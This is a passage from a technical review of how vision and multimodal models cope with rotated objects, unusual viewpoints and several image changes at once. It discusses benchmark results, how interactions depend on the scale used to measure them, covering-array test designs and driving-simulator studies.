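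The measure also has general problems. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that the difference between people and machines is probably real, but kappa is too noisy to rank models. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes some of the low consistency in earlier work to large differences in accuracy. If one observer is right 86% of the time and another 30% of the time, the kappa between them cannot exceed 0.13, however similar their errors are. Differences in accuracy hardly affect Ollikka and colleagues' result, since their hurried people and networks were about equally accurate.

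A simpler comparison supports their conclusion better. The networks were 26 points less accurate on the images that EfficientNet got wrong than on those it got right. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, even when they saw the images for only 40 milliseconds. The images that were hard for EfficientNet were therefore also harder for other networks, but not noticeably harder for people. Most of the multimodal models behaved like the networks, with drops of 17 to 32 points for the two GPT-4 models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two Gemini models dropped by less than 5 points.

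The individual errors suggest that people may rely more on overall structure and the networks more on local detail, which would fit the general human preference for shape. All five networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while most people saw from the overall structure that it could not be one. People who saw a jellyfish for 40 milliseconds could mistake it for a lampshade. The networks did better on this image, possibly because they picked up the fine pattern on its body. The evidence is only a handful of images, and Ollikka and colleagues note that a proper test would have to change an object's texture without changing its structure.

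### Newer multimodal models

The multimodal models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether the newest ones can name objects in unusual poses. Repeating the old test would reveal little, because Gemini 1.5 Flash made only about two errors on the rotated images. A useful new test would need to ask for names without offering a list of options, and to use objects whose 3D models are not on the web.

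*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests related abilities in 16 multimodal models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1, using 7,183 questions about scenes that a robot might face. Each image is difficult because of its material (such as glass), viewpoint, lighting or geometry (such as clutter or objects that hide one another). Some images come from existing datasets, some are new photographs, and the rest are ordinary pictures altered with an image editor. The models have to point to a target, draw a box around it, or answer multiple-choice questions about positions, the state of objects and the next step in a task.

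The best model, an open version of Qwen3.5, scored 58.1% overall, compared with 46.2% for GPT-5.5 and 44.8% for Gemini 3.1. On the 212 questions with extreme viewpoints, such as views from directly above or very low, GPT-5.5 scored 50.0% and Gemini 3.1 scored 42.9%. With so few questions, neither figure differs reliably from the same model's overall score. Extreme viewpoints therefore seem about as hard for these two models as the other difficulties in the benchmark.

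We can't work out from these scores how much the change in viewpoint lowers accuracy, because Wu and colleagues report no baseline for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1. They compare accuracy on the same questions before and after editing only for the open models, and they combine all kinds of edit. The Qwen models lost 15 to 24 points. InternVL3.5 lost almost nothing, but only because it had scored 10.0% on the unedited images.

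The scores also depend on skills other than recognition. Pointing and box-drawing make up 61% of the questions. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 95% of the total area they cover together. GPT-5.5 met this standard 15.0% of the time, but 80.3% of its boxes reached an overlap of 50%, so it often found the right object without outlining it exactly. Every model also had to answer within 64 tokens (short pieces of text), which leaves little room for reasoning. The benchmark has no human scores, so it cannot show whether people would find the same images difficult.

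### Judging how far an object has turned

Judging how far an object has turned is a different skill from naming it. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) makes a related distinction between recognising a rotated image and predicting how an image would look after rotation.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduced OR-Bench to test this kind of reasoning. It uses images of 73 products on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees, and leaves out objects that look the same from several sides, such as round vases. Its 2,109 questions make up eight tasks, most of which show the model two or more views of the same product and ask about the angle between them, so the model never has to name anything. Five people answered a sample of the questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent on five of the tasks for GPT-5.4, which had the highest average of the 12 models tested.

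| Task | Chance | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 50.0 | 97.9 | 100 |
| Is the turn small, medium or large? | 33.3 | 53.1 | 88.9 |
| Is it less than, equal to or more than 90 degrees? | 33.3 | 40.3 | 93.3 |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 11.1 | 34.6 | 56.5 |
| Which image shows the object after a given turn? | 25.0 | 37.5 | 87.2 |

GPT-5.4 nearly always detected that an object had turned, but it was far worse than people at estimating the angle. Its success at detection may not reflect any understanding of objects, because the two images were the same file when the object had not turned. A program that checked for identical pixels would score 100% on detection.

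When asked for an exact angle, people mostly made small errors, such as confusing 30 degrees with 45. Three open models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 92% of the time, although these answers were correct only a third of the time. The models did much the same when they received no images. GPT-5.4 gave one of these three answers 69% of the time.

The models' image features contain some of the information missing from their answers. Wang and colleagues trained a small program to read the rough size of the turn from the image features of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, and gave the model the result as text. The model's accuracy on the question about small, medium and large turns rose from 40.7% to 66.7%. This fits the PoseBench results, in which encoders' features preserved a good deal of information about pose.

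Both OR-Bench and the study by Ollikka and colleagues tested GPT-4o. In the study, it chose the right name for 84.8% of rotated objects. On OR-Bench, it judged the rough size of a rotation correctly only 42.0% of the time, not far above chance. The two scores are not directly comparable because the objects and the number of options differ, but they show why a poor result on OR-Bench is not evidence that a model cannot recognise rotated objects.

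Recognising a place from a new direction is difficult even for some of the latest models. For *4MT-VLM* (2026), Frey adapted a clinical memory test in which the participant sees a landscape with four peaks and must then find it among four landscapes shown from another direction, with new colours and textures. GPT-5.6 Luna was right on all 20 questions in which the direction stayed the same, but on only 31% of the 80 in which it changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65% and 39%. The human scores, apparently from a single person, were 100% and 82%. When Frey made the wrong landscapes less similar to the right one, scores on the questions with a new direction rose to 55% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so both models evidently retain only rough information about the layout.

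Frey also reports a kappa of 0.18 between pairs of models and 0.05 between models and the human observer. The kappa between models and the human could hardly have been much above 0.13, because most of the models answered about 30% of the questions correctly and the person answered 86% correctly.

One type of network has matched people at comparing shapes across viewpoints. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, gave people and networks three images, two showing the same object from different sides and one showing a different object, and tested whether they could pick the odd one out. The objects included both familiar ones, such as chairs, and abstract shapes. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, more than 300 people averaged 78.9 and a network called VGGT scored 83.0, a difference that could be due to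 chance. VGGT uses a DINOv2 encoder as its first stage, but DINOv2 alone scored 28.5.

VGGT was trained on sets of images of the same scene, taken from several positions, to predict where each camera was and how far away each surface was. That training may explain its lead over DINOv2, but the images were also compared differently for each model. VGGT processed the images in pairs and could match parts between them, whereas Bonnen and colleagues computed DINOv2's features for each image separately and then measured their similarity. The task also doesn't require naming the objects.

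## Why can tests that change one factor at a time mislead?

Most of the tests described so far rotate an object and change nothing else, but a security camera may record a car from above, at dusk and in the rain. Predicting the effect of such combined changes from one-factor results requires a rule for combining the separate drops in performance. An interaction is any difference between the rule's prediction and the measured result, so whether there is one can depend on the rule.

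### A two-by-two example

The simplest combined test has two factors with two values each, which makes four conditions, or cells. Suppose that a classifier has the following accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| | Usual lighting | New lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical view | 90% | 85% |
| New viewpoint | 80% | ? |

One-factor tests fill in three of the cells. The new viewpoint alone lowers accuracy by 10 points, and the new lighting alone lowers it by 5. If the losses add up, accuracy with both changes will be 90 − 10 − 5 = 75%.

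A second rule adds the losses in log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the accuracy divided by the error rate, so 90% accuracy means odds of 9 to 1. The new viewpoint lowers the odds from 9 to 4, and the new lighting lowers them from 9 to 5.67. Adding changes in the logarithm of the odds is the same as multiplying the changes in the odds themselves:

$$9\times\frac{4}{9}\times\frac{5.67}{9}\approx 2.52,\qquad \frac{2.52}{1+2.52}\approx 72\%$$

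Now suppose that the test of both changes gives 72%. Write $A_{00}$ for the baseline accuracy, $A_{10}$ and $A_{01}$ for the accuracies with only the viewpoint or only the lighting changed, and $A_{11}$ for the accuracy with both changed. Let $L=\ln\frac{A}{1-A}$ be the log-odds in each cell. The interaction on the two scales is

$$I_{\text{points}}=A_{11}-A_{10}-A_{01}+A_{00}=72-80-85+90=-3$$

$$I_{\text{log-odds}}=L_{11}-L_{10}-L_{01}+L_{00}\approx 0.94-1.39-1.73+2.20=0.02$$

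The same four accuracies therefore show an interaction of −3 points on one scale and practically none on the other.

Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, define interaction on both of these scales and also on a multiplicative one, where each change keeps a fixed share of the correct answers. The multiplicative rule predicts 90 × (80/90) × (85/90) ≈ 75.6%. A cruder rule treats success under each change as an independent event and predicts 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%, which would make 72% better than expected. That prediction is too low here because it counts the classifier's baseline errors twice, once for each change.

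### Which scale to use

Statisticians have known about this problem for decades, and it has no general solution. Walter and Belo note that the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. In simulated data from Rohrer and Arslan's *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, a mentoring programme lowers the share of employees who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. Mentoring helps the on-site workers about four times as much when the effect is measured in percentage points, but it helps the remote workers more when the effect is measured in log-odds.

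Rohrer and Arslan recommend choosing the scale to suit the decision. Someone who wants to know how many images a classifier will misname needs percentage points. In the two-by-two example, that person would expect 25 errors per 100 images and get 28. Log-odds are better suited to testing whether the two changes act on the classifier separately. Researchers who fit a logistic regression, a standard model for right-or-wrong answers, get an interaction term in log-odds. As *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains, that term can be zero while the effects on the probability still interact. It is safest to report the accuracy in all four cells, so that readers can calculate the interaction on either scale.

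Some interactions appear on every scale. If the new lighting lowers accuracy from the canonical view but raises it from the new viewpoint, the reversal will remain under any rescaling that keeps accuracies in the same order. Psychologists call this a crossover. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) traces the distinction to a 1978 article by Geoff Loftus, who explained that interactions without a crossover can disappear when the scale changes.

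### A hidden failure

Suppose that a classifier can recognise a steel kettle by either its outline or its surface. Turning the kettle spoils the outline, and a strong coloured light spoils the surface. After either change alone, the classifier still has one good cue, so its accuracy drops only from 90% to 88%. After both changes, it has no good cue left, and its accuracy drops to 50%, although adding the two losses or using the log-odds rule would predict 86%. Someone who tested only one factor at a time would report that neither viewpoint nor lighting matters much.

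Some real data show failures of this kind whatever scale is chosen. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers of traffic signs and counted an image as robust only if the classifier named it correctly under every change they tried. The share of robust images was 94.7% when they shifted the picture, 93.0% when they rescaled it, and 85.5% when they did both. At most 12.3% of the images (5.3% + 7.0%) failed either separate test, but 14.5% failed the combined one, so at least 2.2% failed only when the two changes were combined. The separate tests may have missed a few failures, however, because they could not cover every shift and size.

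### A hidden gain

One-factor tests can also miss an improvement. Suppose two models both score 98% at the baseline and on every one-factor test, but when all the factors change together, the first scores 70% and the second 85%, perhaps because the second was trained on images in which several factors changed at once. One-factor tests would show no benefit from this training, although it halved the error rate under combined changes from 30% to 15%.

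Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for differences between models to show (a ceiling effect). For example, two models might both score 99.5% at baseline, with each of three changes alone lowering the first to 97.5% and the second to 98.5%. With 1,000 independent images per test, a one-point difference could be due to chance. But each change divides the first model's odds of a correct answer, initially 199 to 1, by about 5.1, and the second's by about 3.0. If the changes do not interact in log-odds, all three together lower the first model to 60% and the second to 88%, a large difference that the single-change tests could miss.

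### Ceilings and floors

Ceiling effects arise because accuracy counts whether each answer is right but ignores the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong class. If a change in lighting lowers every margin by the same amount, it causes errors only on images whose margins were already small. An easy set of photographs has few such images, so the change seems harmless. When the object is also turned, many margins shrink towards zero, and the same change in lighting causes many more errors.

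*Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) analyses the same pattern in people, who are more likely to believe a statement they have heard before. In its model, repetition adds a fixed amount to a hidden plausibility score. With the paper's illustrative values, repetition would raise belief from 50% to 79% for a doubtful statement, but only from about 2% to 12% for an implausible one. In experiments too, the effect on the probability of belief was usually largest for doubtful statements, although the effect on the hidden score could be constant.

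At the other end of the scale, accuracy cannot fall below zero. Suppose that a view from above lowers accuracy from 90% to 15% and a glass surface lowers it from 90% to 10%. Adding the losses predicts an accuracy of −65% for a glass object seen from above, so any possible result will look like a positive interaction of at least 65 points. This is not evidence that glass protects against the change of view. Leinberger suspected a similar floor behind the results for plastic objects. In a test that offers two names, guessing puts the floor near 50%, and the ordinary log-odds rule does not account for that either.

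### Changes that offset each other

Two harmful changes can also partly cancel out. Moving the camera further away makes the object smaller in the image, and using a longer lens makes it larger. Either change alone could cause errors, but together they leave the object at nearly its original size.

Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, reproduce a result from earlier work in which an object detector had to find a rendered sofa from different angles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector scored 0.930 with the camera level and at an azimuth of 225 degrees. Raising the camera by 60 degrees lowered the score to 0.296, and moving it round to 270 degrees instead lowered the score to 0.319. With both changes, the score was 0.649. This is a crossover, because raising the camera lowered the score at 225 degrees but increased it at 270 degrees. A tester who varied only the camera's height would therefore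 reach opposite conclusions depending on the starting azimuth. The example concerns a single sofa, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

Gains on some images can also hide losses on others. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, studied this with six models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They changed six things, including the camera position and the lighting, first one at a time and then all together, always from the same 400 starting points at each level of severity. They call it an emergent failure if the robot succeeds under each change alone but fails under all six, and a compensated success if it fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all six. Let $R_e$ and $R_c$ be the shares of starting points with each outcome. Then

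$$S_{\text{all six}}-S_{\text{each alone}}=R_c-R_e$$

where $S_{\text{all six}}$ is the success rate with all the changes at once and $S_{\text{each alone}}$ is the share of starting points that survive every separate change. If 15% of the starting points are emergent failures and another 15% are compensated successes, the difference is zero. In one of Sawada and Kasahara's conditions, as many as 29.0% of the starting points changed outcome in one direction or the other, although the difference between the two rates was not statistically detectable.

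Chance may account for part of that figure. A robot that succeeded at random 90% of the time under every condition would produce compensated successes from 42% of the starting points, since it would often fail at least one of six separate trials. Sawada and Kasahara found similar rates when they repeated the trials, but random outcomes would also produce similar rates. This problem doesn't arise with most image classifiers, because they always give the same answer to the same image.

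### What it costs to test combinations

Suppose that a test has five factors with 11 values each, one of which is the baseline value. One-factor tests need the baseline and 10 changes of each factor:

$$1+5\times 10=51$$

There are 10 ways to choose two factors out of five, and each pair of factors has 10 × 10 combinations in which both differ from the baseline. Adding all of these gives

$$51+10\times 100=1{,}051$$

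The full grid, which tests every combination of factor values, has $11^5=161{,}051$ conditions. At 1,000 images per condition, the three plans need 51,000, about 1 million, and about 161 million images.

Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as factors are added. Yuille and Liu consider a program that renders one object using 13 settings, such as camera position, light and texture. With 1,000 values for each setting, it could make $10^{39}$ different images. Varying one setting at a time would require only about 13,000 images.

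### Testing part of the grid

One compromise is to draw the value of every factor at random for each image, as the ObjectNet app did with rooms, viewpoints and rotations. The precision of the average doesn't depend on the size of the grid. With 10,000 random images and an accuracy near 80%, the average over all 161,051 conditions is uncertain by only about 0.8 points. But any given pair of values, such as one viewpoint with one kind of light, appears in only about 83 of the images, so the accuracy for that pair is uncertain by nearly 9 points. A failure that occurs only when three factors take particular values would appear in seven or eight of the 10,000 images and might go unnoticed.

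Another compromise is a fractional factorial design, which uses a carefully chosen part of the grid, usually with only two values per factor. A poor choice can confound two factors completely. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives the example of a chemical experiment in which every hotter run also has less catalyst.

Better designs avoid this but still mix up some effects. Three factors with two values each have eight combinations, and half of them can be enough to estimate each factor's effect. Suppose that changing the background has no effect at all, and that viewpoint and lighting together do more harm than their separate losses would suggest:

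| Viewpoint | Lighting | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | New | 90% |
| New | Usual | Usual | 80% |
| Usual | New | Usual | 85% |
| New | New | New | 60% |

The average is 75% with the new background and 82.5% with the usual one, so the new background seems to lower the average by 7.5 points. This apparent loss comes entirely from the interaction between viewpoint and lighting. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, explains that this design measures the effect of the third factor plus the interaction of the first two. The design is safe only if such interactions are small, and a robustness test is supposed to find out whether they are.

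Testing a larger fraction of the combinations solves part of the problem. Five factors with two values each have 32 combinations, and a well-chosen 16 can separate all five single effects and all ten interactions between pairs, as long as interactions among three or more factors are negligible. However, because each factor has only two values, such a design could compare a front view with a quarter turn but would not test the angles in between.

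Covering arrays keep all the values. A covering array of strength two is a list of conditions in which every pair of values from every two factors appears at least once. For five factors with 11 values, 121 conditions are enough. Number the values of each factor from 0 to 10, and let $a$ be the viewpoint and $b$ the lighting. Then set the other three factors to

$$a+b,\qquad a+2b,\qquad a+3b$$

keeping only the remainder after division by 11. As $a$ and $b$ run through all their values, every pair appears exactly once. This takes 121 conditions instead of 1,051 because each condition contains ten pairs at the same time. One-factor tests contain only 210 of the 1,210 pairs, or 17%, and none in which both values differ from the baseline.

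The method comes from software testing. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites evidence that testing combinations of two to four inputs finds more than 90% of software failures. The tests can still miss a fault that appears only when more factors combine than the array covers, so testers often add random conditions, as the related *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) notes.

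Pairs of settings are harder to test in image classifiers than in ordinary programs. An ordinary program that fails on a certain pair will usually fail every time, so one test per pair is enough. A classifier with 80% accuracy gets one image in five wrong under any settings, so a single error is weak evidence of a problem with the pair. For this reason, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) warn in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that testing each combination once may be inadequate. A low score in one of the 121 conditions could also come from any of ten pairs, five single values or a larger combination, so the tester needs more images to find the cause.

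Cody and colleagues also used pairs of values to predict which images a network would get wrong. They trained it on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by the digit, whether it had a closed loop, how much ink it contained, and which of 25 regions it fell into when another network sorted the images by appearance. Among digits rotated by 45 degrees, the network was right on 49% of the images whose pairs of values had all occurred among the upright digits, but on only 18% of those with at least one new pair. This supports the idea that new combinations are hard. But the digit is one of the four factors, so a pair may be new simply because a rotated 6, for example, looks like another digit. Part of the drop would then come from how they defined the pairs.

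### How many images an interaction needs

A gap is the difference between two accuracies, and an interaction combines four, so it carries more sampling error. With $n$ independent images in each cell and an accuracy near $p$ in all of them, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}}=\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}\qquad\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{interaction}}=\sqrt{\frac{4p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p=0.8$ and $n=1{,}000$, the standard errors are 1.8 points for a gap and 2.5 for an interaction. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far on either side, so a gap is uncertain by about 3.5 points and an interaction by about 5. The interaction of −3 points in the first example could easily be due to chance. Reducing the uncertainty to 3 points would take about 2,700 images per cell, and the test would still miss a true interaction of that size about half the time. Walter and Belo report the same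 problem in medicine, where clinical trials of two treatments are often too small to detect interactions.

Using the same objects in every cell usually reduces the uncertainty. The tester can then calculate the interaction for each object from the model's four right or wrong answers and average the results. An object that the model never recognises contributes zero to this average instead of adding noise to a single cell. If the answers in any two cells have a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty falls from 5 points to about 3.5.

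Repeating objects within a cell has the opposite effect. A thousand images of 50 objects contain less information than a thousand images of different objects, because a model that cannot recognise one kettle may fail on all 20 images of it. The analysis should therefore treat the object as the unit. Sawada and Kasahara did something similar for their 40 robot tasks. They repeatedly drew whole tasks at random and recalculated the result, which showed how much it varied with the choice of tasks.

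Testing many pairs also produces false alarms. If none of the 1,000 paired changes in the five-factor example had a real interaction, about 50 would still appear significant at the usual 5% level. Retesting significant pairs on a second set of images can show which interactions are real.

### What one-factor tests do well

A one-factor test can identify a cause with little testing, because only one thing has changed. If accuracy is 72% in a combined test, the tester can't tell how much of the loss is due to viewpoint, lighting or both together without also knowing the results of the separate changes. One-factor tests are also easy to extend. A sixth factor with 11 values adds 10 conditions to the 51, but makes the full grid 11 times larger. With so few conditions, a tester can use small steps, which is how Abbas and Deny found that accuracy is lowest near a quarter turn.

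Failing a one-factor test is also more informative than passing one. If a model fails when an object is turned under ordinary light, it has a weakness regardless of how it performs under other lighting. But passing that test doesn't rule out failure when the lighting changes too.

This makes one-factor tests a sensible first stage. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, first changes each factor alone to determine which ones a model is sensitive to and how strong the changes should be, then selects combinations to test. This selection can miss harmful combinations. In the kettle example, neither the turn nor the coloured light alone lowers the score by more than 2 points, so a tester who combined only the factors that did the most harm individually would never try them together. Adding some randomly chosen combinations reduces this risk with little extra testing.

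## What happens to accuracy when several factors change together?

Few studies report all four accuracies needed to measure how two factors interact. Some have the right images but publish only averages or results for one factor at a time, and others test networks that steer a car instead of naming objects.

### Seven million images of single and combined changes

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, rendered about 7 million images in which they varied five factors, singly and in combination: pose, position in the picture, size, background and the colour of the light. The images showed 3D models, 50 in each of 54 classes, in front of photographs of places such as cities, homes and lawns.

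About 1.1 million of the images change one factor at a time, with 101 values for each factor except background, which has 25. Another 3.1 million change two factors together on a coarser grid of 11 values each, or 10 for background. The remaining 2.7 million change all five, using 1,000 random combinations per object. The full grid has 11⁴ × 10 = 146,410 combinations, so the 1,000 used for each object cover less than 1% of it.

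Ibrahim and colleagues took 11 pretrained networks, trained each further on images with every factor at its baseline value, and tested it on new objects. They did this once with fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network, and once with linear evaluation, which keeps the network fixed and trains only a simple classifier on its features. The table gives averages over the 11 networks.

| | Fine-tuning | Linear evaluation |
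|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy (%) | 82.7 | 72.3 |
| Gap for pose (points) | −50.0 | −42.0 |
| Gap for background | −22.1 | −26.2 |
| Gap for size | −20.2 | −22.7 |
| Gap for position | −6.4 | −5.8 |
| Gap for light colour | −3.2 | −2.1 |

Changing the pose reduced accuracy by 50 points, by far the largest loss. This is much larger than the 29.5 points that Abbas and Deny found on ObjectPose, perhaps because these networks had just learned the 54 classes from objects in a single pose.

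Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that networks cope well with changes in position and light colour because these are easy to imitate by shifting a picture or altering its colours. Turning an object, resizing it against a fixed background or replacing the background is much harder to imitate this way. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. As with Leinberger's ranking, the order of the factors also depends on how far each one varied.

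The baseline is less precise than you would expect from the size of the dataset. Nearly all the baseline accuracies in the paper's detailed tables are multiples of 1/54, so they probably come from one new object per class. With 54 images, an accuracy of 83% has a standard error of about 5 points. That error is far smaller than the loss from pose, but it makes small differences between networks hard to trust.

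The paper also concludes that fine-tuning makes networks less robust, because the average gap over the five factors grows from 19.8 points under linear evaluation to 20.4 under fine-tuning. That conclusion depends on one network, MAE. Under linear evaluation, MAE scored only 21.1% at the baseline, so it had little accuracy to lose, and its average gap was 7.2 points. Fine-tuning raised its baseline to 73.3% and its gap to 30.5 points. For the other ten networks, the average gap shrank from 21.0 to 19.4 points with fine-tuning.

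### The missing combined results

The paper's text and tables give no accuracy for test images in which two factors, or all five, change. Some charts in its appendix cover changes in all the factors, but for networks that had also seen all of them vary in training. The paper therefore doesn't show whether networks trained on ordinary views lose more or less accuracy from a combination of changes than the gaps for each factor alone suggest.

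The missing accuracies also can't be worked out from the one-factor gaps, because the result depends on how the losses are assumed to combine. The five average losses after fine-tuning add up to 101.9 points, more than the baseline accuracy, so subtracting them all gives an accuracy of −19%. If each change removed a fixed share of the correct answers, accuracy would be 16%. Adding the losses in log-odds gives 3%. A measured accuracy of 10% would be higher than two of these predictions and lower than the third.

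Pairs that include a mild factor would be more informative. For pose and light colour together, the three rules predict 29.5%, 31.4% and 28.3%. If the measured accuracy were 15%, that would indicate an interaction under all three rules. The paired images in the dataset would allow this comparison.

PUG, a family of datasets rendered in Unreal Engine, and 3DB, a testing tool built on the 3D program Blender, can also vary an object's pose, background, lighting and surface texture in the same image.

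A smaller benchmark of damaged photographs has the same gap in its results. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, Dai and Berleant (2021) used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They added random black and white pixels or a finer kind of noise, or rotated the picture by up to 60 degrees. They also combined the black and white pixels with each of the other two changes, in both orders. The order can matter because noise added before a rotation turns with the picture.

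The 69 test sets had 500 images each, and one set was clean. VGG19, the most accurate of three networks trained on clean images, scored 94.9% on the clean set and averaged 91.1% over all 69. AlexNet fell from 92.1% to 85.3%, and ResNet-50 from 91.2% to 88.6%. These averages mix clean images, single changes and pairs, so a large interaction in a few pairs would hardly affect them, and they do not reveal whether any pair lowered accuracy more than its two changes did separately.

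### City streets at night

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, report many more results for combined changes, but they test driving. Their networks receive images from a car's camera and control its steering and speed in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. Each test drive lasts up to 200 steps, or just under 7 seconds, and ends early if the car makes a serious error, such as leaving the road.

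A driving network can do well without identifying any objects, as long as it stays on the road. Its errors also build up, because a bad turn changes the images the camera records next. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about classifiers, though driving networks also have to handle changed images.

Most of the networks learned from drives in the countryside on dry summer days with cars on the road. Mallak and Maalouf then changed one, two or three of five factors: the scene (countryside or city), the season, the weather, the time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. On average, moving to the city lowered success by 31.2% and driving at night lowered it by 31.0%. Changing both lowered it by 28.6%, less than either change alone.

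Averages over networks can hide differences in which networks and drives they include, but the paper lists one network's scores for each environment. This network used the image features of BLIP-2, which had the best overall results, and it learned only from the countryside drives described above. Its baseline score was 100%. The table compares its scores when two factors change together with the scores expected if the separate losses added up.

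| Changes | First change alone (%) | Second change alone (%) | Expected with both (%) | Measured with both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and night | 60.6 | 92.1 | 52.7 | 84.8 |
| City and animals | 60.6 | 97.3 | 57.9 | 63.6 |
| Night and animals | 92.1 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 86.2 |
| Autumn and animals | 96.6 | 97.3 | 93.9 | 99.2 |
| Spring and animals | 98.2 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 99.3 |

In four of the five pairs, the measured score is within 6 points of the expected one. Each score comes from about 100 drives, so chance could explain much of these differences. In the fifth pair, the city at night, the network scored 32 points higher than expected. Night lowered its score by 8 points in the countryside but raised it by 24 in the city. Because the effect changes direction, this interaction does not depend on the choice of scale.

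Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes edges easier to see at night. But the same network also scored higher in the city when it rained during the day, which street lighting would not explain. It reached 80.7% on rainy daytime city drives, about 20 points more than on dry ones. The dry daytime drives may have been unusually hard, because of strong shadows, which rain and darkness remove, or because they were recorded on a more difficult stretch of road.

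The second explanation applies generally to simulators built from recordings. A city drive at night presumably comes from a different recording than a city drive by day, so the road and traffic may differ along with the light. A rendered test could show the same street in both conditions.

### The season-and-night pair

The largest loss of accuracy from two changes was 81.0%, when the season changed from spring to summer and the time from day to night. Mallak and Maalouf take this as evidence that the two changes together reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects.

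The published figures do not establish this, because the paper's text gives no separate loss for going from spring to summer. It gives a 15.2% loss for going from summer to spring, but a network trained in one season may react differently from one trained in another. A change of season can also be very damaging in daylight, since going from autumn to spring lowered success by 84.6%, more than this pair did.

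The two losses probably also come from different networks. Measuring the loss from spring to summer requires a network trained in spring, and the only one the paper describes was trained on five recorded drives without pretrained features. It was weak in general, averaging 45.4% under changed conditions. The 31.0% loss from darkness appears to be an average that includes much stronger networks. The difference between the two figures may therefore be due more to the networks than to season and light.

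A fair comparison would include the spring-trained network's scores on a summer day, a spring night and a summer night. If the summer day alone caused most of the 81% loss, darkness would have added little.

### Do pretrained features stay above 85%?

Mallak and Maalouf also average each network's scores by the number of factors changed. They say in their summary that networks with pretrained features stay above 85% under three changes, and later that they stay above about 85% under two or three. The table gives the averages in per cent. The last two networks, one a transformer and the other convolutional, had no pretrained features.

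| Features or network | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| CLIP | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| DINO | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| Transformer, no pretrained features | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Convolutional, no pretrained features | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |

The claim is correct for three changes, but for two changes DINO falls short by 3 points and CLIP by less than one. The averages also obscure some low scores. The BLIP-2 network scored just 60.6% when the only change was from countryside to city.

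All three pretrained networks did better with three changes than with two, but for BLIP-2 the choice of environments, rather than the third change, explains most of the rise. Its averages cover five environments with one change, seven with two changes and only three with three changes. The environments with two changes include the dry city by day with animals, where it scored 63.6%, while none of those with three changes is a dry city by day.

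A better comparison pairs each of the three environments that have three changes with one that differs only in having cars instead of animals. BLIP-2's average accuracy is 89.8% with animals and 88.2% with cars, so adding the change from cars to animals made little difference.

The transformer without pretrained features lost 37 points with the first change but only about 7 with each further one. This could mean that later changes matter less, but the averages again cover different environments. The convolutional network scored about 40% however many factors changed. It may already have been near its minimum score because even a poor driving model can complete some easy stretches of road.

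The number of changed factors is a crude measure of difficulty. Replacing cars with animals and replacing the countryside with a city both count as one change, but the first lowered BLIP-2's accuracy by less than 3 points and the second by nearly 40. A benchmark that reports only the number of changes may therefore rank an easy pair of changes as harder than a difficult single change.

### Edited road scenes

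Another way to combine changes is to edit an existing image. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tests a network that chooses a car's steering and acceleration from images of a simulated town. This is also a control task, but it is closer to an ordinary image test because each image gets one answer and the car does not drive on.

The researchers wrote rules based on Virginia's driving code. One rule states that a car in the leftmost lane, and not in an intersection, must not steer left. For each rule, they started with 100 images on which the network behaved correctly. They then used an image generator to change a chosen feature of each image, such as the lighting, while trying to keep everything else the same. Ten edits per image gave 1,000 tests for each feature.

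The network broke the rule about steering left in 29.1% of tests when the edits changed the lighting, in 26.7% when they changed traffic-light poles, and in 51.3% when they changed both. Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify the network's weakness.

More images certainly failed with both changes than with either one. But two unrelated changes would also produce more failures, because an image could fail for either reason. If the two changes acted independently, the expected failure rate would be

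$$1-(1-0.291)(1-0.267)\approx 48.0\%$$

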